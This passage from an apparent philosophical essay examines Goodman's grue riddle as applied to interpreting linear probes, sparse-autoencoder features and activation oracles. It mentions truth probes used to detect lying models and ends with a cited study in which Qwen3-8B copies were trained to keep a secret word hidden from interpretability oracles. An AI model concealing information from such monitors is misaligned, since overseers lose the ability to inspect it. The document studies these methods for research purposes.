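| Llama-2-7B | No penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| | Reference | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

The unpenalised probes read the target best but had almost no effect on the output. For Llama, the intervention error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Held-out data would have revealed the problem with that probe, because its reading error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new people. But on the small transformer, the unpenalised probe read held-out sequences about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, and interventions along it still did nothing.

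As the penalty grew, the reading error rose steadily, while the intervention error fell to a minimum and then rose again. So even among probes, simpler is not always better. When λ is very large, the weights become proportional to the covariances, which for a yes/no label gives the same direction as the difference between the two classes' average activations. This may help explain why directions built from averages changed colours so much more reliably than trained probes did in the experiments by Savietto and colleagues.

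In Llama, the best ridge direction largely ignored the top principal component, even though that component's variance was about 6,700 times that of the ridge direction, so ridge regression didn't simply pick whatever varied most. But Emneby and colleagues chose λ, the strength of the penalty, by looking at the intervention errors, so the method didn't set it automatically. They tested only one large language model, and their theory covers numerical targets, whereas most probes predict categories. They claim only that ridge regression removes one known way of missing the directions a network uses, not that it must find them.

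A good intervention score also does not establish what a direction represents. Everyone in the Llama experiment was born between 1900 and 1999, so the results fit "birth year" and "birth year, for people born in the twentieth century" equally well.

### The simplicity of a whole explanation

Perhaps we should judge a label by how well it fits into an account of the entire network. Scorzato gives the example of a joke conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld doesn't exist. Its believers have to hold that people rarely lie, except for those who say they have lived in Bielefeld. They could define "Ξ-people" as everyone outside that group and say that Ξ-people rarely lie, which is as short as saying that people rarely lie. But to gain from this, they would have to use "Ξ-people" everywhere else in science, and every survey would have to ask whether the respondent had lived in Bielefeld.

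A grue-like label for a direction can also complicate the explanation of a model's behavior. Suppose that a captioning model writes "red" whenever the score is high, and that its captions are correct both by day and at night. If we read the direction as detecting red, we need to add only that the captions follow it. If we read it as detecting the day-night rival, we also have to say that later layers reverse it at night. If the captions are wrong at night, the "red" reading may need the extra clause instead.

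This is a better use of simplicity than comparing words, but it works only once we have evidence from night pictures, because neither reading needs an exception on day pictures alone. The invariance theorem's constant can also matter even when the explanations are long. Two accounts of a network with a million parts may differ only in the label on one direction, and then their lengths differ by a few dozen bits, which a change of language can reverse. The choice of language stops mattering only when the rival reading causes complications in many places.

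Simplicity, then, mostly picks out a convenient decoder. A moderate weight penalty is worth using because it steers a probe away from directions along which activations vary little, which the network may not use. But whether the resulting direction follows colour at night depends on what the network stores and how strongly, not on whether the direction has a short name. To infer that a direction detects red because it is easy to read, we would also need a reason to think that networks store most strongly the properties for which we have short words.

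## Naturalness as a reason to prefer one reading

Red things seem to resemble one another whatever words we have for them. A tomato by day and a fire engine at night look alike in colour, but a tomato by day and a lime at night don't, even though both satisfy the day-night rival. Philosophers call a property *natural* to the extent that it groups things by real resemblance rather than by stipulation, and many have answered Goodman by saying we should project only natural properties.

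Some philosophers think the structure of the world makes a property natural, and others think human perception does. When we interpret a probe direction, the network itself could also determine which properties are natural.

### Innate similarity and natural kinds

W. V. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, connected Goodman's puzzle with what he called our innate flair for natural kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than human interests and actions. Quine tied kinds closely to similarity, pointing out that two green emeralds are more alike than two grue emeralds when one is green and the other blue.

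In a passage that Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, Quine gives a reason why our sense of similarity might tell us something about unobserved cases. He suggests that natural selection shaped it, at least where it leads to successful predictions. He adds that it changes as a person matures and eventually gives way to standards of similarity from scientific theory, as when biologists stopped counting whales as fish. Colour becomes less important in this process. In a line quoted in *Simple Colours* (2009), Quine says that colour "is king in our innate quality space, but undistinguished in cosmic circles".

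Natural selection gives us some reason to expect red berries to be alike in other ways, such as ripeness. It gives us much less reason to expect a direction in a network to score red things alike by day and at night, because it did not shape the network directly. But the human sense of similarity has influenced the network's training data. Digital cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor, and people chose and labelled many of the pictures on which networks train. This is a decent reason to test "red" before stranger hypotheses.

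### Lewis's perfectly natural properties

David Lewis, another American philosopher, wanted a notion of naturalness that doesn't depend on us. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish. On his view, this would be true even if intelligent life had never existed. The most natural properties, which Lewis called *perfectly natural*, are together enough to describe the world completely, and he expected physics to identify them. Other properties are more natural the shorter and simpler their definitions are in terms of these.

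This fixes the language in which we measure a definition's length, so a grue-speaker can no longer complain that the measure favours our vocabulary. "Red" would need a very long definition in terms of particles and light, but the day-night rival would presumably need a longer one, since it has to cover red, green and the difference between day and night scenes.

The Encyclopedia credits Theodore Sider with the worry that properties like green and grue may have only infinitely long definitions in these terms. Neither definition would then be shorter, so the two properties would be equally natural. Pruss (2021) adds that greenness is physically so messy that a standard strict enough to exclude contrived predicates may also exclude "green". We are also far from having discovered the perfectly natural properties. Pruss therefore proposes to measure complexity from the properties that are most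 natural *for us*, the ones we observe directly. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* distinguishes the naturalness that matters in metaphysics from the naturalness that makes it rational to project green and not grue.

The difference matters for interpreting probes. Suppose a probe is built from average daytime activations. At night, it ranks red above green if the network stores colour more strongly than the day-night rival, and green above red if the rival is stronger. "Red" has the same physical definition in both cases, so Lewis's measure favours the same reading of both directions, and that reading is wrong for one of them.

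We could adapt Pruss's proposal and measure complexity from whatever the network stores most strongly. This would give a different answer for each network, as it should. But we would have to find out what the network stores before we could use the measure to choose a reading.

### Convex regions

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometrical condition for a property to be natural. He represents things as points in a *conceptual space*, whose dimensions are the respects in which people find things similar, such as hue, saturation and brightness for colour. The closer two points are, the more similar the things they represent. A property corresponds to a region of this space, and Gärdenfors proposed that it is natural only if the region is *convex*, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

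Green passes the test, because any shade between two shades of green is also green. If we add a time dimension, grue fails, because its region switches from green to blue at time *t*.

*On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) gives good reasons to care about convexity. A learner can extend a convex category by interpolation, and sorting things by their closest typical example produces convex regions. Activations are also points in a space, so one might apply a convexity test to a probe.

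But every linear probe passes the convexity test. The score of a point halfway between two activations is the average of their scores. In the invented example, the tomato scored 2.0 and the brick 0.3, so the point halfway between them scores 1.15. Every other point between them also scores between 0.3 and 2.0. So if two activations score above zero, everything between them does too. The activations that a linear probe counts as "red" form a *half-space*, everything on one side of a flat boundary, and half-spaces are always convex. For the same reason, "not red" passes, and so does a probe that reads the day-night rival from its own direction.

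The test is informative only if we chose the dimensions of the space independently of the probe. We can use colour *c* and light *l* again, now allowing values between −1 and +1. A bright red car late in the afternoon might be at (1, −0.2), and a faintly green hedge in the middle of the night at (−0.2, 1). Both satisfy the day-night rival. The point halfway between them, (0.4, 0.4), is a reddish thing early in the night and does not satisfy it. The rival's region is therefore not convex, whereas the region for red, where *c* is above zero, is convex.

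A grue-speaker uses a different colour dimension *g*, which equals *c* by day and −*c* at night. In the space of *g* and *l*, the rival is the region where *g* is above zero, which is convex. The point (1, −0.2) is still a bright red thing in the afternoon, but (−0.2, 1) is now a faintly red thing in the middle of the night. The point halfway between them, (0.4, 0.4), is a greenish thing early in the night, so "red" is not convex in this space.

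Tětková and colleagues prove that every *affine* change of coordinates, such as a rotation, stretch or shift, preserves convexity. The change from *c* to *g* isn't affine, because it flips the night half of the space and leaves the day half unchanged.

Gärdenfors can reply that we aren't free to choose *g*, because people's judgements of similarity determine the dimensions. This is fair, but it makes human perception the standard. Mormann argued in 1993 that convexity often fails to separate natural predicates from the rest, and he connected the problem with the old question of whether the geometry of space is a matter of convention. In *What are natural concepts*, Douven and Gärdenfors (2019) proposed that natural concepts are the cells of an optimally designed similarity space. That may explain why some ways of dividing a space serve people better than others. The best division for a network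 could still be different, since a network has different tasks and limits.

Even if we accept *c* and *l* as the right dimensions, convexity excludes only one of the three rivals constructed earlier. The other two, "red or night" and "red and day", had the scores *c* + *l* + 1 and *c* − *l* − 1. Both scores are weighted sums, so the regions where they are positive are convex. There is also no reason to expect the natural confounders in truth probes, such as Alice's opinion, to occupy non-convex regions.

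### Norton's reply to the symmetry argument

The symmetry between *c* and *g* is another form of Goodman's symmetry between green and grue. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that Goodman's symmetry causes no trouble, whether or not it is complete.

Suppose first that it's complete, so that every fact we can state using "green" has a matching one using "grue". Norton compares this with physics, where two descriptions that differ only in this way usually describe the same facts. For example, imagine that every length and duration doubled overnight and every mass halved. If we leave gravity aside, no measurement could reveal the change. The frequency of the light from an emerald would fall from 550 terahertz to 275, which is infrared. But every clock would also run at half speed, so we would still measure 550.

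We can say that emeralds turned infrared while everything else changed to match, or that nothing happened. Even if these are different facts, nothing we can express distinguishes them. If "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" were related in this way, our rules of induction would not be at fault for supporting both equally.

In practice, the symmetry between "green" and "grue" is incomplete. Norton points out that gems of the same type generally have the same colour, while no similar regularity holds for grue-like properties, and this gives us a reason to prefer "green". He thinks that all inductive inferences ultimately depend on such local facts, and that no universal rule could replace them. We know the fact about gems through further inductions in gemmology and chemistry.

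We can apply both parts of the argument to a probe. Let *s* be its score, and let *l* be −1 by day and +1 at night, as before. "Detects red" means that *s* = *c*. Suppose a grue-speaker describes colours by *g* = −*c*·*l* and scores by *s*′ = −*s*·*l*. The sentence becomes *s*′ = *g*, which is the same hypothesis in a different notation. For a red car at night, *s*′ = *g* = −1, so the original score *s* is +1, as "detects red" implies.

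The day-night rival is a different hypothesis, *s* = *g*. It translates the colours but not the scores, so it predicts a score of −1 for the red car at night. Norton is right that a rival of this kind can't be defended by appealing to a perfect symmetry. A computer prints the score as an ordinary number at any time of day, so one picture taken at night can show which prediction is correct.

To apply that picture, however, we need something like the fact about gems. One candidate is that a direction which follows a property under one condition generally follows it under others. The evidence from truth probes doesn't support this as a general rule, since some of them reversed on negated statements in early layers but not in middle ones. The facts that favor one reading over another therefore have to concern the particular layer and kind of input.

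It's also easy to mistake evidence about an object for evidence about the probe direction. A spectrometer can show that the paint on a car reflects the same wavelengths at midnight as at noon. This settles which predicate to project for paint, but not which predicate the direction tracks.

### Predictive features that people can't see

Quine's account suggests that we do well to start with the similarities we notice. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Cameron Buckner asks whether networks might do well by starting with different ones.

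An *adversarial example* is an input altered so that a network misclassifies it. In a well-known case, researchers changed a picture of a panda so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, and a network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Many researchers assumed that networks made such mistakes because they had fitted noise in their training pictures.

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that features people can't perceive carry information about what a picture shows. Networks they trained only on adversarial pictures classified ordinary new pictures well. When they removed the imperceptible features from a set of training pictures, networks trained on the result were harder to fool but less accurate on natural pictures.

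Buckner argues that this reopens a question Quine seemed to have settled. Quine justified our sense of similarity by its success, but that success doesn't show that other ways of grouping things would fail. Buckner's example is protein folding, where the network AlphaFold outperformed models built on principles scientists understood, possibly by using complex patterns spread across whole chains of amino acids. If such patterns predict how proteins fold, a scientist who cares about prediction has little reason to reject them for being unfamiliar.

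Buckner does not conclude that every predictive feature is real. Some may be *artifacts*, which carry information but come partly from the way a system processes its input. We can use a lens flare to locate the light source, even though the flare is not in the scene. Similarly, Buckner used to get a migraine aura when cycling through a particular forest, because of sunlight flickering through the trees. For a while the aura predicted that forest perfectly, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

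A feature that humans can't see may still be real rather than an artifact. Birds with four kinds of colour receptor see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to most of us. Buckner suggests checking whether a feature reappears when quite different methods analyse the same data, and whether intervening on it changes anything in the world. A migraine aura fails the second check, because medicine that stops it changes nothing in the scene the person is looking at.

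The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues matter for interpreting probes because they show that networks learn rivals to our categories. The feature that a network uses to identify pandas is correlated with pandas in ordinary pictures but not in altered ones. But the experiments measured the networks' accuracy on ordinary pictures, so they have the same weakness as every held-out set. They don't show how well the imperceptible features would work on new kinds of pictures.

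### Would success otherwise be a miracle?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue more optimistically from the success of networks, adapting the *no miracles argument* that Hilary Putnam made famous. Scientific theories accurately predict things nobody has yet observed. It would be a miracle if they did so while being completely wrong, so we should believe that they are roughly true and that things like electrons exist.

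Networks also make accurate predictions about new data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that this too would be a miracle unless the networks' internal representations corresponded, at least roughly, to things in the world. They then apply the argument to explanations of networks. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts a network's activations at every layer. Suppose also that these activations carry information about a property, that the network uses this information, and that researchers can make the network mistake one case for another by changing the activations. Then it would be a strange coincidence if the explanation didn't roughly match what the network does.

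The second application has strict requirements. An explanation that met them would deserve a good deal of trust, but a single probe's score falls far short of them. The first application is weaker than it looks, for a reason critics of the original argument have often given. Scientists discard unsuccessful theories, so we shouldn't be surprised that the remaining ones succeed. Training likewise keeps whatever settings work on the training data, so the success that needs explaining is success on inputs unlike those in training.

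A high success rate can also mislead when there are many candidates. Suppose we consider 1,000 readings of a direction, one of which is correct, and each incorrect reading has a 5 per cent chance of passing our tests. About 50 incorrect readings will then pass along with the correct one, so a reading that passes has only about a 2 per cent chance of being correct, even though each incorrect reading was unlikely to pass. Ayonrinde and Jaburi know that one formal version of the no miracles argument neglected such base rates, and they refer readers to a later version that avoids the mistake.

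Goodman's riddle raises a further difficulty. If a direction follows the day-night rival, its success on day pictures is no miracle, because the rival coincides with red on all of them. The argument supports the claim that the direction follows something real in those pictures, but that could be either red or the rival.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also allow for *alien concepts*, which affect a network's behaviour but which humans can't understand. They hope there are few or none, but leave this as a conjecture. A network could therefore represent the world accurately in terms that match no human word.

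### Searching for a concept by its shape

We may be able to find a concept inside a network without deciding in advance which inputs it applies to. Kaarel Hänni and colleagues propose writing down the relations that a concept must satisfy, then looking for a feature that satisfies them. The idea comes from *Ramsification*, a philosophical method of defining new terms through a theory that uses them. For example, given the toy theory "Electrons have charge. Things with charge tickle you. Electrons cause lightning," we let "electron" and "charge" mean whatever makes these sentences as true as possible.

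Hänni notes that some convoluted meanings will probably also fit the relations, which is Goodman's problem again. To address this, Hänni proposes searching only among the features that a network has learned. A network keeps features because they are useful, so most of the convoluted candidates should be missing. In effect, Hänni uses what is natural for the network to choose among the meanings that fit the relations.

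The main example is contrast-consistent search, which looks for a feature that takes opposite values on a statement and its negation. Farquhar and colleagues showed that this relation alone leaves far too many candidates. Hänni suggests adding further rules of logic. If A is true and B is false, for example, then "A and B" is false. A feature that swaps truth and falsehood marks A as false but B and "A and B" as true, which breaks the rule that "A and B" is true only if both parts are. The rule for "and" therefore excludes the swap, which the rule for "not" can't do.

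These rules don't exclude Alice's opinions. If she is consistent, her opinions obey all of them, and so do the facts in a consistent piece of fiction. Any set of beliefs that could all be true together obeys them.

Hänni describes a similar difficulty with finding a model's goals. The utility of a gamble should be the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. But the expected value of any quantity satisfies the same relation. For example, a gamble with equal chances of 10 and 20 millimetres of rain has an expected rainfall of 15 millimetres, whether or not anyone wants rain. A search for this relation could therefore find a model's expectations about the weather instead of its preferences. Hänni suggests training or prompting the model so that its preferences become more prominent, which amounts to adding evidence from outside the relations.

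The restriction to learned features is sensible, but it needs a list of them, and Hänni admits that nobody yet knows how to produce one. It also can't exclude a rival that the network has learned. The model in the experiment with Alice represented her opinion because the prompt made it relevant, and some models store exclusive-ors with no obvious use.

### Do networks converge on human categories?

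This would matter less if networks grouped things as we do. Tětková and colleagues provide some evidence that they partly do. They took pairs of activations that a model assigned to the same class, marked ten evenly spaced points on the line between them, and let the rest of the network classify each point. A second test followed paths between neighbouring activations instead of straight lines.

Human-defined classes were roughly convex in the activations of models of images, sound, human movement, text and medical scans. This held even for models trained without labels, and the more convex a class was in such a model, the more reliably the model tended to recognise it after further training with labels. So the activations of these models suited human categories even before the models were trained with labels.

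This result is automatic at the last layer, because the final step that assigns the classes is linear, but not in earlier layers, which are followed by many non-linear steps. However, the lines ran only between activations of pictures from the test collection. If a collection has no night scenes, its classes can look perfectly convex regardless of how the network handles such scenes.

A convex class also needn't be one that people would recognise, so *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) treats convexity and agreement with people as separate quantities. It measures agreement using an odd-one-out task, in which a person picks which of three things belongs least with the other two. For a network, the odd one out is the item left over after finding the two closest activations.

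Networks can also converge on features that people don't share. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they become larger and better at prediction. They think the no miracles argument might explain this, since better predictors would all approach the true structure of their data. But adversarial examples made for one network often fool others into giving the same wrong answers. These networks have apparently learned the same features, which people can't see.

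People have some access to these features, though. Buckner cites an experiment by Zhou and Firestone (2019), who showed people images that look meaningless but that networks classify with confidence. When people guessed which labels a network would assign, they did better than chance on most of the images.

Probes trained on the same data can also behave differently in models whose representations have largely converged. The models that von Klinski and colleagues tested may well represent much the same properties overall, but probes trained on one training set gave opposite results on compliance in two of them.

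### When people and the network group things differently

Suppose people find "red" natural, but a particular network stores the day-night rival more strongly. To predict a probe's scores at night, we should use the network's grouping, because our own sense of similarity doesn't affect the scores and the physics of paint affects them only through the pictures.

How natural a word is to people still matters, because it determines how they will understand the label. Someone who reads that a direction "detects red" will automatically expect a high score for a red car at night. The more natural the word, the more readily we extend it to cases that the network may group differently. When the network's grouping does differ from ours, the familiar name is most misleading for inputs that nobody has checked.

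One remedy is to limit the claim to conditions where the groupings agree, for example by saying that the direction "detects red in daylight scenes". Another is to look for a different direction that follows colour at night as well. We could also introduce a new word for the property the network represents. This would be easy for the day-night rival, because we can tell from a picture whether it shows something red by day or something green at night.

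Predicting the score from a label would be much harder for the imperceptible features in the panda picture. We could name such a feature, perhaps accurately, but we couldn't use the name to predict the score for a new picture, because we couldn't tell whether the name applied without running a network on the picture.

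## Entrenchment: preferring the predicates already in use

Goodman's own answer to the riddle relies on how people have used predicates in the past, not on short definitions or real resemblance. People have used "green" many times to predict the colour of things they hadn't yet seen, but almost nobody has used "grue" that way. Goodman called this record of past projection *entrenchment*, and in chapter IV of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* he based a set of rules on it.

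### The rules

The rules apply to generalisations of the form "All Fs are G". Entrenchment matters only if a hypothesis is *supported* (some examined case fits it), *unviolated* (no examined case contradicts it) and *unexhausted* (some cases remain unexamined). Before time *t*, "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" both meet these conditions.

When two qualifying hypotheses conflict, the better entrenched one overrides the other. According to Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, the winner needs a much better entrenched predicate in one position, F or G, and one at least as well entrenched in the other. Both hypotheses here are about emeralds, so "green" beats "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Goodman's three resulting categories:

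- A hypothesis is **projectible** if it qualifies and every hypothesis that conflicts with it loses to a better entrenched one.
- It is **unprojectible** if it doesn't qualify, or if a better entrenched hypothesis overrides it.
- It is **nonprojectible** if it qualifies and nothing overrides it, but the same is true of some hypothesis that conflicts with it.

Strictly, entrenchment belongs to the class of things a word picks out. Every prediction made with the French "rouge" or the German "rot" therefore adds to the entrenchment of "red", and a new word for exactly the red things would be as entrenched as "red" from the start.

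We can apply these rules to the six daylight photographs from the invented example. The traffic cone scored 0.5, so "every photograph with a positive score shows something red" is already violated. But only the tomato and the fire engine scored above 1, which leaves these two hypotheses:

> Every photograph that scores above 1 shows something red.
>
> Every photograph that scores above 1 shows something red by day or something green at night.

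Two photographs support each hypothesis, none violates either, and plenty remain to be checked. If a night photograph scores above 1, the first hypothesis implies that it shows something red, and the second that it shows something green. Both hypotheses use the predicate "photograph that scores above 1", so the choice depends on their other predicates. "Red" has a far longer record of use, so the first hypothesis overrides the second.

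The rules don't help with natural confounders. In Jayabahu's game, a probe trained on conversations with allies fits both "high-scoring answers are true" and "high-scoring answers are what the instructions prescribe". People have made predictions about both truth and what instructions require for thousands of years, so neither hypothesis clearly overrides the other. Both are therefore nonprojectible. This seems right, because the researcher shouldn't choose between them before testing the probe on a conversation with an opponent, where their predictions differ.

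A predicate that people have rarely projected can *inherit* entrenchment from a more general one. Suppose a direction seems to detect burgundy. Few people have projected "burgundy", but the class of burgundy things is a colour, and people project colours all the time. A rival that means burgundy by day and teal at night has no such parent predicate, so we prefer "burgundy".

### Bags of marbles

Goodman also explained why a single observation sometimes supports a generalisation strongly. Suppose we empty several bags of marbles from a stack and find that each contains only one colour, although the colour differs between bags. We then draw one red marble from a new bag. One marble is normally weak evidence about a whole bag, but here we can reasonably expect the rest to be red. If the earlier bags had contained mixed colours, the red marble would have given us little reason to expect this.

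The difference comes from the *overhypothesis* "Every bagful in this stack is uniform in colour". It doesn't mention red, but if one marble from a bag is red, it implies that the rest of that bag is red too. The fact Norton cites, that gems of the same type generally have the same colour, is also an overhypothesis. Norton thought such facts made a universal rule of induction unnecessary, whereas Goodman made them part of such a rule.

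An overhypothesis has to be projectible too. Goodman invented the word "bagleet", which applies to naval fleets and to one particular bag of marbles. Fleets that are each painted a single colour support "Every bagleet is uniform in colour", but they are not evidence about the marbles in the bag. Because "bagleet" has no record of use, the overhypothesis adds little support to the hypothesis that the marbles are all one colour. More specific overhypotheses also count for more, so other bags from the same stack are better evidence than bags in general.

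### An overhypothesis for probes

A direction is like a bag, and its scores on different pictures are like the marbles. The overhypothesis we would want is:

> Directions found this way at this layer respond to colour whatever the lighting.

To support it, we could find directions for blue, yellow, brown and other colours from day pictures alone, using the same network, layer and training procedure, and then test each direction on night pictures. Suppose we test twelve and all of them work. If more than about 22 per cent of such directions failed at night, twelve chosen at random would all pass less than 5 per cent of the time. The twelve successes would therefore give us some reason to trust a new direction for red that we had checked only by day. But the twelve colours are not a random sample of everything a network might represent, so we could infer little from their success about a direction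 for truth.

For red, testing a few night pictures would be quicker. The overhypothesis is more useful when nobody can run the direct test. For instance, if a model has never been caught lying, researchers could find the model's directions for other properties and check whether they still work when the user becomes hostile.

Earlier results suggest that such an overhypothesis must be quite narrow. Probes trained on the same set of true and false replies passed the compliance test in one model and failed it in two others. The failures contradict the claim that directions found from these data track truth whatever the instructions. Limiting the claim to one model and one layer avoids these counterexamples but leaves fewer directions that could support it.

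The same riddle arises one level up. If nobody has tested a direction under sodium street lamps, the results also fit "respond to colour in any lighting except sodium light". Under Goodman's rules we prefer the version without the exception, but only because of the same habits that led us to prefer "red".

### When do two hypotheses conflict?

Howard Kahane argued in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965) that Goodman's solution fails like the other proposed solutions. He gave counterexamples to the theory as a whole and to particular parts of it. In a later exchange about the rules, he objected that the notion of conflict between hypotheses can't be made clear.

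This problem arises easily with probes. The tomato and the fire engine are both shiny, so "every photograph that scores above 1 shows something shiny" has the same support as the version with "red". If hypotheses conflict only when they can't both be true, these two don't conflict, and we may project both. If hypotheses conflict whenever they disagree about an actual case, whether these two conflict depends on whether some photograph of, say, a matt red wall scores above 1. We would then have to look at the unexamined photographs to find out whether the rule applies to the two hypotheses. The same problem arises with "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which disagree only if some emeralds are still unexamined at *t*.

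Dorst reports that Zabludowski published a series of ingenious attacks on the theory between 1974 and 1982, and that Goodman and Joseph Ullian answered them. Most philosophers dismissed entrenchment without considering these details, because it seemed too much a matter of chance to support a logic of induction.

### Is past use an accident?

People might have formed different habits, and it's hard to see why the habits they did form should be evidence about emeralds. Goodman accepted much of this. He described the predicates we project as "chance choices sanctified by habit", and thought they had become the right ones through use.

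This sounds less strange given what Goodman was trying to do. Dorst separates two tasks, saying which inductions are acceptable and saying why they are. Goodman took on the first and thought that, as with deduction, doing it left little of the second to do. Putnam defended this in his foreword to the fourth edition. We judge our practices and our standards by each other, a process Putnam compared to a spiral and which Goodman, like the pragmatist philosopher John Dewey, didn't regard as a vicious circle. That is a reasonable defence of Goodman's account as a description of human practice, but it gives a researcher no assurance that a network will do what human practice leads us to expect.

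Quine had hoped that natural selection would explain why our habits work. Goodman replied that "green" and "grue" would have been equally useful to our ancestors, since the two differ only in the future. He also argued that an innate tendency to prefer some predicates would have to respond to a feature that those predicates share. If we could identify that feature, we could use it as the criterion instead of the tendency.

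Goodman was equally unimpressed by other criteria. In 1960, Barker and Achinstein proposed that we can represent a projectible predicate in a single picture. They thought green needs only one pigment, but grue needs two. Goodman answered that black and white cross-hatching could represent grue in one picture. Only our customary ways of drawing exclude this, so the criterion indirectly relies on habit.

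Dorst extends this reply to Jackson's 1975 proposal. Jackson says we should not project "All Fs are G" if we know that the Fs we have examined all share some condition H and would not have been G without it. Had we first examined our emeralds after the date in the definition of "grue", they would still have been green, and therefore not grue. Dorst objects that such claims depend on which imaginary situations we count as most similar to the actual one, and a grue-speaker would judge similarity differently.

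Even if Dorst is right, Jackson's condition identifies what we need to know about a probe, which is whether these red things would still have scored high if someone had photographed them at night. We know that an emerald's colour doesn't depend on when we first look at it, but we know nothing comparable about a newly found direction. We can check, though, by photographing the same tomato again after dark.

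Another reply to the charge of accident is that grue-like predicates would have a terrible record if people had used them, whereas "green" has a good one. Take a version of "grue" whose date was 1 January 1900. Anyone who projected it would have been wrong about every emerald first examined after that day, and the same is true for any other past date.

This is fairly persuasive for emeralds, but the evidence for probes is much more mixed. Some truth probes reversed when the user was an opponent or when the true answer broke a formatting rule. An interpretation that included these reversals would have predicted those scores better than "detects truth" did.

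### Which class has become entrenched?

Dorst himself objects that Goodman can't tell which classes are entrenched. Parents teach children the word "green" by pointing to grass and Christmas trees, all of which have also been grue. If the parents try to explain what they mean, they have to use other general words, and the same doubt applies to those. So the record of past use fits both the class of green things and the class of grue things, though it was supposed to favour the first.

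The philosopher Saul Kripke raised the same doubt about arithmetic. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. You might have meant "quus" by "plus", where quus gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Your past answers don't show whether 68 plus 57 should be 125 or 5. Dorst concludes that learning which classes are entrenched is no easier than learning which classes matter in nature.

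This does little to support the day-night rival. People have always called fires and tail-lights red at night, so past use of "red" excludes that rival. But past use is less helpful in conditions that speakers rarely discuss, such as a white car under a red neon sign. In those cases the label itself is unsettled, in addition to anything we don't know about the network.

### Word lists and contrast pairs

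Researchers who interpret probes rarely mention entrenchment, but they rely on it whenever they choose labels. Dorst considers solving the riddle by writing down a list of the projectible predicates, with a dictionary as a good start. He suspects Goodman would reply that the list works only if its words keep their traditional meanings. A researcher's label set is a list of this kind, made up of words like "red", "horse" and "true", so the day-night rival is never a candidate.

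This can make an ordinary reading look better supported than it is. Suppose a direction follows the day-night rival, and a researcher compares its scores on day pictures with two hundred everyday words. "Red" fits perfectly and ranks first. Its lead over "round" or "wooden" is evidence against those words, but not against predicates missing from the list, such as the day-night rival.

Contrast pairs have a related problem. To find an honesty direction, a researcher might compare a model's activations after "be honest" and after "be dishonest", and name the difference after the word that changed. But the difference includes everything the instruction affected, which may be more than the familiar property that the word names. One such probe failed von Klinski and colleagues' compliance test.

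### Descriptions written by language models

Some methods produce far too many directions for people to label. One is the *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call the dictionary's entries *features*. They typically collect the text on which each feature is most active and ask a language model for a short description of the feature. The description is a content hypothesis, and the collected text is its sample.

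A common way to score a description is to give it to another model, which predicts how active the feature will be on each word of new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. A simpler test treats the description as a yes/no classifier. Suppose a feature is active on 200 of 10,000 passages. The description "mentions something red" applies to 100 passages, and the feature is active on 80 of these. The description's *precision* is 80 per cent (80/100), and its *coverage* is 40 per cent (80/200).

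If we had looked only at the 50 passages that activate the feature most strongly, they might all have mentioned something red. We would have missed the 20 passages that mention red without activating the feature and the 120 that activate it without mentioning red. But precision and coverage, like the results of any held-out test, apply only to the collection we test on.

Carefully chosen negative examples make the test harder. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) uses concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that draws them from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. One label is about references to objects in JSON, a format for storing data. The benchmark includes *hard negatives*, such as code that handles data structures but never mentions JSON, which can expose a detector that responds to programming in general. But the label defines the right answer, so the benchmark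 tests whether a method can detect what the label means, not whether the label was right about the original feature.

Balasubramanian and Feizi also tested how well several methods describe whole activations. Their own method, HARP, requires no training. It stores 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, along with the text surrounding each activation. To describe a new activation, a language model looks up similar stored ones, proposes a theme they share and builds a direction for it. It then removes that direction from the activation and searches again for the next theme. The model is not given the text that produced the new activation.

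HARP was compared with a sparse autoencoder and an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Each method listed five concepts for the average activation of a passage, either a summary of a US Congress bill or a short Wikipedia text. Another language model judged how many of the passage's main concepts each list covered and how important the listed concepts were. HARP's coverage was 1.6 to 1.9 times that of the other methods. The sparse autoencoder's descriptions were often vague, and near-duplicates made up 24 per cent of the oracle's concepts for the bills and 31 per cent for Wikipedia. On the hard negatives, HARP's AUROC was 0.10 higher than the oracle's.

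At first, HARP couldn't identify the subjects of the bills, because its collection contained too few legal documents. Adding a small set of other legal texts fixed this. Balasubramanian and Feizi suggest that the trained methods are like compressed databases too, and lose any concept that was poorly represented in their training data. If so, whether a description mentions a theme depends partly on how common the theme is in the tool's own corpus. This is a kind of entrenchment that has little to do with the network under study.

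The scoring favours familiar concepts too. The judge compared each list with the passage or with concepts that people had written down for it. A list can match the passage well without showing what a direction will do on other text. If the network had represented the passage in a way that people have no word for, a correct description would probably have scored badly.

### Oracles that learn not to report a word

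Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found a case where an oracle trained on the same network it was describing did worse than one that wasn't. They trained copies of the language model Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon". Some copies gave hints without saying the word, and others refused to help.

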